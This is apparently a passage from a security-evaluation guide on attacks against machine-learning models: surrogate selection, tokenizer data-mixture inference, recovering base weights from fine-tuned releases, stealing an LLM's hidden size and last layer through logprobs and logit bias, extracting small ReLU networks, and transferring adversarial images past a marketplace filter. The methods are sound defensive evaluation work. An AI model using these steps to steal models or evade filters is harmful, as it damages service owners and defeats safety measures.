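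### Surrogates for closed models

If a service runs on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, the attacker has no base model to download. She can still look for an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models four months behind the best closed ones in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. An evaluation that assumes no open model is as capable as the target may therefore be out of date within months.

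For attacks to transfer, the surrogate should make the same mistakes as the target. Two models with equal test scores can make different mistakes, so a capable model is not necessarily a good surrogate. The evaluator can use Nikolić and colleagues' μ to look for the open model that agrees with the target most often. Agreement on single tokens doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer, so the evaluator can then try several models.

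Identifying a closed model helps an attacker even if she has no surrogate. Pasquini and colleagues point out that she can develop her attack through the model vendor's own interface and use it on the application only when it is ready. The application's owner then sees few of her queries, and limiting queries to the application does little to slow her.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes these methods under "Create Proxy AI Model". It lists three ways to get a proxy (its word for a surrogate): train one on material gathered about the target, train one on the target's replies, or use an existing pre-trained model. The last option includes both the target's exact base model and an unrelated model of similar ability, so a report that cites the catalogue should also state how the proxy is related to the target.

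### What a tokenizer reveals about training data

A published file can reveal information that its developer meant to keep private. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed this for tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into one token and repeats this thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order, so each entry shows which pair was most common at that point.

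Suppose the attacker wants to know how much of the text was English and how much was computer code. She collects samples of both and counts pairs. In this simplified example, "th" makes up 30 of every 1,000 pairs in English and 10 in code, while a pair of spaces makes up 10 in English and 40 in code. If the developer's tokenizer merged "th" first, the share of English, a, must satisfy:

30a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 40(1 − a)

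This gives a ≥ 0.6, so at least 60% of the text was English. Every later merge adds more inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the mixture that fits them best. Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data behind GPT-3.5's was code.

The method doesn't reveal individual records, only the proportions of categories for which the attacker has samples. Developers may also build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. Most companies that fine-tune a model reuse a public tokenizer, so the method can reveal proportions in the base model's data but nothing about the company's own. If the support company had built a tokenizer from its customer records and published it, the evaluator would have to test it for this leak.

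### Recovering original weights from fine-tuned versions

Several published models can together reveal weights that none of them contains. The reason lies in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune cheaply. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 16 needs only about 131,000 numbers. An adapter file contains such corrections. A developer can also add them to the original weights and publish the sum:

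Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) considers an attacker who has several of these sums but not W. One sum is not enough to recover W, because each correction she might subtract from it would give a different answer. With several, she can look for a single W that differs from each sum by only a low-rank correction.

1. Take the average of the published matrices as a first guess at W.
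2. Subtract the guess from each published matrix, and keep only the strongest low-rank part of the difference as an estimate of that model's correction.
3. Subtract each estimated correction from its published matrix, and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Researchers have recovered the original models behind the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral, using a few fine-tuned versions of each. Recovery matters most when the developer withheld the original, for example because it lacked the safety training that the published versions received, and is unnecessary when the original is public. An evaluator should look at all of a developer's releases together, since a model that was safe to publish alone may not be safe once several other versions fine-tuned from the same original are available.

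### The inventory for the support company

The support company's evaluator could list the customer's offline resources as follows.

| Item | What the customer can get | How closely it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A complete copy | Identical to the company's starting point |
| Tokenizer | A copy, included with the base weights | Identical, because the company did not change it |
| Image encoder and decoder | None | Not relevant, because the model handles only text |
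| Public training sets | Part of the base model's web text, and public collections of support conversations | Web text partly the same, conversations similar in style only |
| Training recipe | The base developer's guide to fine-tuning | Likely but unconfirmed |
| Adapters | Several that other users have published | Same base, different data |
| Sibling models | The base developer's own chat model, and other companies' versions | Same base, different data |
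| Fine-tuned weights | None | Private |
| Support records | None | Private |

The evaluator should download each item from an ordinary account to confirm that an outsider can get it. She should also date the list, because a rival could later publish a version of the same base model fine-tuned on support conversations, which would be a much better surrogate than anything in the table. She should record where each file came from, because the base model's developer could have planted a weakness in the published weights.

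## Testing what queries reveal about the model itself

The inventory lists the support company's fine-tuned weights as private because nobody can download them, but an attacker may still be able to calculate something about them from the interface's replies. In 2024, two groups of researchers did this to commercial language models, and one group recovered an entire layer of weights. Providers have since restricted the outputs that both groups relied on, but a company that runs its own model may still return them.

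### Why scores reveal the hidden size

A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(p). Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g(p)

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. W has one row for each token and h columns. The hidden size, h, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096.

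This difference makes h visible from outside, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed. Suppose an attacker can see every score. She sends n prompts and writes the scores for each one as a column of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the n hidden vectors, then:

Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of earlier columns. It stops growing at h, however many prompts she sends. Here is an invented model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2:

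| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| no | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| refund | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| sorry | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Column C is the sum of columns A and B, so the third prompt added nothing new. If every further prompt also gives a combination of A and B, the hidden size is 2.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which splits Q into three matrices:

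Q = U Σ Vᵀ

The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much Q varies in each independent direction. In the example, they are about 17.3, 1.5 and 0. Rounding would make the last value tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop between one value and the next. For five of six open models, this gave a hidden size within about one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

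### Recovering the last layer

The same decomposition gives the attacker a version of W. Suppose that the rows of W in the example are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and that the hidden vectors for prompts A and B are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Columns A and B of the table are then W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are those two hidden vectors. The attacker has the product but doesn't know G. With many prompts, she uses the decomposition to average out the rounding errors, and gets:

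U Σ = W G

Here U and Σ keep only the h directions with large singular values. Carlini and colleagues proved that queries alone can never reveal W exactly, because a model with a different last layer and matching changes in its earlier layers could return the same scores for every prompt.

An attacker with the base model may be able to avoid this limit. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work on models with a public encoder and a private final layer. If the developer trained only the final layer, the attacker can run the public layers to calculate H. She can then solve Q = W H for a final layer that gives the same probabilities as the real one, which completes a working copy of the model. An evaluator should ask which layers the developer trained before deciding that leaking one layer is harmless.

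### From five log-probabilities to every score

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the score of every token. OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could combine the two features to recover every score.

A log-probability is a token's score minus a number that is the same for every token at that position. The attacker takes the most likely token, R, as a reference and adds a large bias B to four other tokens, so that all five appear in the reply. If y is a returned log-probability, the original score of token i relative to R is:

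zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For example, if she adds a bias of 12 and the token's log-probability comes back 4 higher than R's, its original score was 8 lower than R's. She repeats this with the next four tokens until she has scores for the whole vocabulary. To find only the hidden size, she needs slightly more than h scores for each prompt.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar attack at the same time. They estimated that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 calls per prompt. They also found that OpenAI's interface gave slightly different answers to identical queries, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They used the gap between the two most likely unbiased tokens to identify which version had answered, so they could sort the replies and continue, although the variation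 made the attack more expensive.

The attacker needs fewer calls for later prompts. Once she has h independent lists of scores, where h is the model's hidden size, every other list is a combination of them, so she can calculate a new one from about h of its entries. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 calls for a hidden size of 4,096.

### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI

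OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024. They ran the full attack on ada and babbage and estimated what it would cost on the other three.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
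| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. With the best-fitting G, the typical error in the recovered weights was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights had an error of about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

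Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers estimated the hidden size at 4,096 because developers often choose powers of two and faulty replies could have raised the measurement. From that unconfirmed estimate, they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token.

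The measurement is good evidence that the hidden size is at most about 4,650. The estimate of 4,096 is much weaker because it assumes the size is a power of two, which isn't true of every model. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, and two versions of LLaMA use 5,120 and 6,656. Finlayson and colleagues also noted that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model used only some of its weights for each token. An evaluator who finds a hidden size should report it separately from any guess about the number of parameters.

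### How providers responded

Both groups' attacks depended on seeing how a logit bias changed the log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned.

Without log-probabilities, the attack takes more queries but is still possible. At temperature zero, an attacker can raise the bias on another token until it replaces the most likely one, and the smallest bias that does this equals the gap between their scores. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues recovered scores to 18 bits of precision with an average of 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when they had log-probabilities.

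Removing the logit bias altogether is a stronger defence. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists of scores without the logit bias. But customers use it, for example to stop a model from producing certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers offer a list of banned tokens instead, and warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak scores over many queries.

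### What interfaces return today

The 2024 results no longer apply to the largest services. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds.

Customers who ask OpenAI's newer reasoning models for log-probabilities may get an error. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In its API reference, on the page *Create chat completion*, OpenAI warns that support for parameters can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI also lets customers turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra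 or GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator should test both modes where they exist, because an output missing in one may appear in the other.

Documentation and casual tests are easy to misread. Microsoft publishes a sample reply from GPT-5 in which the log-probability field is empty, but the sample request did not ask for log-probabilities, so the empty field doesn't show whether the model can return them. In another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias and refused log-probabilities, the combination that the temperature-zero attack needs. But an interface may accept a setting and then ignore it, so the evaluator has to check that a bias changes the reply.

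### Recognising a model from its scores

In a 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues define a model's image as the set of all score lists the model can produce. Two models with different last layers almost always have different images, so a single complete list can show which model produced it. They took a list from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and compared it with the images of versions from earlier and later in the same training run. The list fitted only the image of the version that produced it.

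This gives an attacker another way to identify a base model. If the support company's fine-tuning left the last layer unchanged, its model's scores lie in the public base model's image. Customers can also use the image to monitor a service. If the scores for a prompt change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only the earlier layers. If the image changes too, the provider has changed the last layer.

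The image doesn't reliably prove that a score list came from the model, because anyone who has recovered the image can make up new score lists that lie in it. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues therefore proposed a signature that is harder to fake. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and every genuine score list lies on the ellipse's surface.

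An attacker who wants to forge such a list would first have to find the ellipse, which takes about h²/2 complete lists. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, these would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The time needed to calculate the ellipse from those lists grows with the sixth power of h. Finlayson and colleagues recovered an ellipse accurately for a model with a hidden size of 64, and extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They caution that growth at a fixed power of h falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee, and they could not rule out a faster method.

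### Exact extraction of small networks

An attacker can recover every layer of some small networks. The best studied of these are ReLU networks. Each neuron in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with one input and one neuron:

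f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) + 1

An attacker sends a model the inputs 0 and 1 and gets 1 both times. She then sends 3 and 4 and gets 7 and 13, a slope of 6. The line through these two points meets the flat line through the first two at x = 2, so she writes her copy as 6 × max(0, x − 2) + 1. Her copy has different weights from the original but computes the same function, which researchers call functionally equivalent extraction.

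With many inputs, the change in slope at a kink gives one neuron's weights up to a scaling factor. The attacker must also work out which side of the kink the neuron is active on, a step called sign recovery. Once she has every neuron in the first layer, she can calculate that layer's output and attack the next layer.

A 2020 extraction method needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time, which grows much more slowly, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They applied their method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

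These attacks need precise numerical outputs, but later ones use only labels. The attacker searches for inputs where the label flips. Together, these inputs form a boundary between the classes. The boundary bends where a neuron switches, and the attacker uses these bends instead of the kinks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, report that extracting a network of 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core.

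*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then claimed polynomial time for deep networks too. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes this. A neuron that is almost always active produces almost no bends, so the attacker cannot easily find its weights, and ignoring it causes errors. Finding an input that switches the neuron off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. Ito and colleagues propose a way around the problem.

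Researchers are still working on the remaining obstacles. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses sign recovery from labels, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) concerns attackers who do not know the network's architecture. An evaluator testing a small ReLU classifier with numerical inputs, such as a fraud detector, should consider full extraction possible even if the interface returns only "fraud" or "not fraud".

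### Why this has not worked on large language models

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why the ReLU methods do not extend to commercial language models. The attacker has to change an input by tiny amounts to measure slopes, which a prompt made of whole tokens does not allow. Language models also use activation functions other than ReLU, and contain components such as attention that the methods cannot handle. The models' interfaces return numbers with limited precision. The models are also far larger, and even the smallest LLaMA has nearly 6,000 times as many parameters as the 2023 image classifier.

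The last-layer attack avoids these problems by starting from the output, but it stops after one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because everything before W is non-linear.

Attackers may have other regularities to exploit. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built matrices from the scores of many prompts combined with many possible replies, and found that these matrices also have approximately low rank. They could generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the theory of learning a model from this structure. An attacker who succeeded this way would reproduce the model's behaviour without learning its original weights.

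### What each fact is worth to an attacker

| Recovered fact | What the attacker gains | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | A rough idea of the model's scale | All the weights |
| Image | A way to recognise the model and notice updates | Every earlier layer |
| Last layer, up to G | About 2% of the weights, for a model like the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | G and every earlier layer |
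| Last layer, when all the others are public | A working copy | Nothing she needs to run it |
| Every layer of a small ReLU network | A working copy, and gradients for further attacks | Nothing she needs to run it |

For a large closed model, the information in the first three rows is of little use on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model. A rival who wants a usable substitute would do better to train a model on the target's replies. Finlayson and colleagues recommend keeping the outputs that reveal this information available, so that customers can check which model they are getting.

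That recommendation gives little weight to other things that scores can reveal. Attackers can use full lists of probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt, and knowing the image makes those lists easier to collect. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the query had not asked about. A leak of the support company's system prompt would probably matter more than a leak of its model's hidden size, which anyone can already read from the base model's files.

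### The test to run when outputs change

The support company's interface returns five log-probabilities per position and, according to its profile, offers no logit bias, so the customer cannot choose which tokens she sees. Even if the same five tokens appeared every time, a matrix with five rows has a rank of at most five, which is too low to reveal a hidden size in the thousands. The last-layer attack should therefore fail, but one new setting could change that. Forum users have found that the parameters OpenAI accepts vary by model, sometimes without documentation, as in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. The evaluator should repeat this test after every change to the model, the serving software or the available settings.

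1. From an ordinary customer account, request log-probabilities and a logit bias, separately and together, even if the documentation omits them. Repeat this in every reasoning mode and on every platform where the model is available.
2. Put a large bias on an unlikely token. Check whether the token appears in the reply and whether the returned log-probabilities change.
3. If either changes, use it to recover the scores of a few hundred tokens for several prompts. Compare them with the true scores, calculated from the weights, and count the queries each one took.
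4. Round the true scores to the precision that the interface allowed. Run the decomposition offline on more than h prompts and more than h tokens, and check whether the singular values drop at the known hidden size.
5. If they do, recover the last layer from the full vocabulary and measure its error after fitting G. If the developer trained only the last layer, calculate H from the public model and try to recover a working copy.
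6. Multiply the queries per score by the number of scores needed, and report the total with its price.

Working offline saves the evaluator many queries. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, an attacker who collects 4,500 scores for each of 4,500 prompts, four scores at a time, needs about five million queries. If step 3 recovers no scores, the evaluator should run the same code on a local copy of the model with the logit bias switched on, to check whether a bug in her test caused the failure.

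## Testing whether attacks on a public base model carry over

An attacker who has the target's base model can design an adversarial example on it, where she can calculate every gradient, even if the target's interface reveals no weights. She then sends the target only the finished input. The evaluator has to measure how often such inputs also fool the target.

Suppose an online marketplace downloads a public image encoder, fine-tunes it to recognise prohibited goods, and blocks any listing whose photograph the model labels as a weapon. A seller who wants to list a knife downloads the same encoder. She doesn't have the fine-tuned weights or the marketplace's training photographs, and every blocked listing puts her account at risk.

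### Why an attack can survive fine-tuning

An encoder E turns a photograph x into a list of numbers called a representation. The developer adds a head, h, which is one or more new layers that turn the representation into a label:

f(x) = h(E(x))

If the developer trains only the head, the target contains an exact copy of E, so two pictures with the same representation get the same label, as in Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting method. The seller therefore doesn't need to know anything about the head. She can look for a slightly altered photograph of her knife that has the same representation as a photograph of a garden spade.

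If the developer also trains the encoder, the two representations no longer match exactly. But fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well and often changes them only a little, so much of the representation stays the same. Roughly, the attack still works if it moved the photograph's representation further than fine-tuning did. Since some developers change the encoder much more than others, a success rate measured on one downstream model may not apply to another.

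### Which examples to count

The usual measure is the transfer success rate. If y is the correct label and x′ the altered input, Arakelyan and colleagues define it as:

(number of test inputs with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of test inputs)

The target's error rate on altered inputs includes inputs that it got wrong before anyone altered them. Suppose the marketplace's classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 630 of those. The attack worked on 70% of the photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, but if the other 100 stay wrong, the error rate is 73%. If the classifier were right only half the time, an attack that did nothing would score 50%.

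Suya and colleagues' survey, *SoK*, notes that the attacks it covers are about making a model mislabel images it had labelled correctly. The evaluator should therefore use only those inputs:

(number of inputs with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of inputs with f(x) = y)

The evaluator should keep inputs in the denominator of the attack's success rate even if their altered versions failed to fool the surrogate. If the seller doesn't upload a photograph because it failed on her own computer, she still hasn't got her knife past the filter. Excluding these failures measures how often an example that fools the surrogate also fools the target, which is worth reporting separately. For a targeted attack, the evaluator should leave out inputs that already receive the label the attacker wants.

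### What else an attacker needs to know

Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models. Developers had pre-trained these models by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. For example, a model might learn to add colour to grey pictures or to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. The team fine-tuned in four ways, training either the whole model or only the head, with a head of one layer or three. They used four data sets, which were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes), a set of pet breeds and a set of flowers.

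Each classifier was the target in turn, and the others made from the same base served as surrogates. A surrogate with the same data set and technique as the target represented a well-informed attacker. Any difference represented something the attacker had guessed wrongly, such as the data set. This gave about 20,000 comparisons. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes small steps and, after each one, trims any pixel change larger than ε back to ε.

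Compared with a white-box attack, the attack lost the most effectiveness when the attacker did not know whether the developer had trained the whole model or only the head. Not knowing the data set weakened it less, and not knowing the number of layers in the head weakened it least. Arakelyan and colleagues chart these losses and also give figures for a related measure, entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probabilities more evenly across the labels. The F-statistics in the table compare the differences between groups of models with the variation inside each group. A value near 1 or below means the grouping made no detectable difference.

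| How the targets differed | F, original images | F, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model or head only | 0.00 | 1,238.7 |
| Data set | 2,812.25 | 1,184.1 |
| Layers in the head | 5.64 | 0.36 |

Targets with a trained encoder and targets with a frozen one had similar entropy on ordinary images but very different entropy on adversarial ones. These figures describe the targets, so they support the ranking of the attacker's knowledge only indirectly. When the same analysis grouped the results by the surrogate's technique, F was only 0.5 for the choice between training the whole model and training only the head. How the developer trained the target may therefore matter more than whether the attacker copies that choice.

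The other results were similar. When the developer had trained only the head, attacks from surrogates succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. When the developer had trained the whole model, the attacks did much worse, and extra knowledge hardly helped. The attacks were also less effective on the pets and flowers. Average transfer success for each base ranged from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10, but only from 25% to 50% on the flowers. Some of the highest rates may be misleading, because they include the target's ordinary errors. Transfer success reached almost 99% on CIFAR-100 for bases that had learned to add colour, perhaps partly because those bases made poor classifiers.

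### Attacking the base alone

Arakelyan and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains no surrogate. Their "backbone attack" (backbone is another word for a base model) changes the image to make its representation point in a different direction:

maximize 1 − cos(E(x), E(x′)), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way. The attack can start with a little random noise, because the gradient is zero when x′ and x are identical. It then follows the same steps as PGD. The attacker can't choose the new label, and the attack may fail if the head doesn't use the part of the representation that changed.

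This simple attack did better than almost all the surrogates with new heads, and often came close to white-box success. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that it beat Square, a strong black-box attack, but they allowed Square only 10 queries per image. Square usually needs hundreds or thousands, so we can learn little from this comparison about an attacker who can query freely.

The finding that the base weights help an attacker about as much as everything else comes from comparing the backbone attack with attacks that used surrogate models. The surrogates matched the targets' data set and fine-tuning technique but had different final weights. They also came from the same base as the targets, so this comparison shows that the fine-tuning details add little for an attacker who already has the base, but not how much they would help one who doesn't. The experiment also covered only one base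 model.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The seller may need a particular label, such as "garden tools". Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, developed a targeted attack that uses only the public encoder. The attacker picks a "threat image", which for the seller could be a photograph of a spade. She then trains a second network, G, to produce a different small change for each photograph she gives it. Training minimizes:

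2 × ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

Here t is the threat image. The first term brings the two representations closer together, and the second keeps the change small. The seller doesn't need to know the marketplace's list of labels, because her knife should receive whatever label the classifier gives the spade.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders, each pre-trained on CIFAR-10 by a different method. They trained G on CIFAR-10, STL10 or Animals10, which have ten classes each, and attacked classifiers built for each of the three data sets. The table shows how often the classifier gave the altered image the label of the threat image, averaged over the ten encoders.

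| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL10 classifier | Animals10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93% | 61% |
| STL10 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Animals10 | 99% | 95% | 98% |

The averages combine very different results. When the attacker had CIFAR-10 images and the classifier was for Animals10, success ranged from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. These rates also include images that already belonged to the class the attacker wanted. When the classifier gave every CIFAR-10 image that label, it was still correct for 10% of them.

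In those tests, the developer had trained only the head. Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned six of the encoders on STL10 together with their heads, and attacked the fine-tuned models using the original encoders. Average success was above 99% for five encoders and 84% for the sixth. They attribute this to how little the encoders changed during fine-tuning.

This seems to contradict the 352-model study, in which training the whole model greatly reduced transfer. One likely reason is that nine of the ten classes in STL10 also appear in CIFAR-10, so the encoders had little new to learn from fine-tuning. The encoders were also small. Lei and colleagues attacked one larger model, CLIP, with success rates from 68% to 100%, but did not include it in the fine-tuning test. A marketplace that trains its whole model on photographs of weapons should measure how often attacks transfer to that model instead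 of assuming either result applies.

### Defending only against public models

An evaluator could also test how well a target withstands attacks generated on every relevant public model. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers treat these attacks as the main threat to train against. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. Developers normally assume a white-box attacker, which makes the trained model less accurate on ordinary images.

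Sitawarin and colleagues argue that this is a large sacrifice for protection against an unlikely attacker. A company can keep its weights secret, return only labels, limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns. None of these measures stops someone who prepares an attack on a downloaded model and uploads the finished image. The researchers therefore assume an attacker who has every public model trained for the same task but cannot train a model or carry out a query attack. This assumption suits services that catch an attacker after one failed attempt, such as login systems.

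Their defence trains the target on attacks made in advance from three or four public models, each trained in a different way. They tested the target against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported its lowest accuracy. The columns marked AT show the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture.

| Data set | AT, no attack | PubDef, no attack | AT, strongest transfer attack | PubDef, strongest transfer attack |
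|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 78.5% | 36.2% | 62.3% |

An undefended ImageNet classifier was right 80.4% of the time without an attack and 0% of the time under the strongest attack. PubDef outperforms adversarial training partly because it makes fewer errors on unattacked images. But even among the ImageNet images each model classified correctly without an attack, the strongest attack made PubDef misclassify at least 21% and the adversarially trained model at least 43%.

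The 24 public models were classifiers already trained for the target's task, so the results do not cover an attacker who has the base model that the developer fine-tuned to make the target. That base model would be a much closer copy of the target than any of the 24.

### What happens when the attacker can do more

A white-box attacker reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and PubDef also does badly against query-based attacks. The next table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Square attack, which uses the scores the model returns. The last three rows include a separate defence that adds random noise to every input.

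| Defence | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Noise only | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef and noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef did slightly better than adversarial training, but it lost much of its advantage on ordinary images. Most of the gain came from the noise, which raised even the undefended model from 0.2% to 66.2%. An attacker who knows about the noise could send the same image several times and average the scores, so an evaluator should test this attack before relying on the last row.

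Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect data, pay people or use the target to label it, and train a new surrogate, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from leaving one kind of public model out of PubDef's training. Without models trained to withstand blur and similar damage to images, accuracy under the strongest CIFAR-10 attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9%. Leaving out an ordinary model lowered it by only 5 points. A new surrogate trained in an unfamiliar way could therefore reduce accuracy severely, while one resembling the public models might have little effect. For the marketplace, the assumption that nobody will train a surrogate is weak, because the seller can download the encoder and needs to train only a head.

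### Giving every attack the same surrogates

Comparisons between attacks can also be misleading if the attacks use different surrogates. For example, the published claim that ODS-RGF was better than Square did not hold once Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same surrogates. Similarly, an evaluator who tests query attacks without the base model may report a number of queries as safe when an attacker with the base model could succeed with fewer.

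*SoK* describes two ways to combine surrogates with queries. The attacker can use a surrogate to choose a better starting image or more promising changes to try, or use the target's replies to improve the surrogate. *SoK* also recommends giving transfer attacks equal running time instead of equal steps. A fast attack can then take more steps, and it sometimes outperforms a slower one that looked stronger when both took the same number of steps.

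A less similar surrogate sometimes works better than the most similar one. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 architectures. They used 8 small surrogates to attack 16 large models, with 2,000 ImageNet pictures and changes of up to 16 out of 255 to each pixel value. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The first row is averaged from their results for individual models.

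| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, by a small margin for ordinary targets and a very large one for adversarially trained targets. Under attacks from ordinary surrogates, the adversarially trained targets were wrong on 52% of the pictures, but they were already wrong on 36% before the attack (first row).

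Awad and colleagues examined which pixels influenced the models most. An adversarially trained model relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. They suggest that attacks on the features of whole objects transfer more widely because different models share those features more often than details of texture and background. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that adversarially trained source models tended to produce stronger attacks, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

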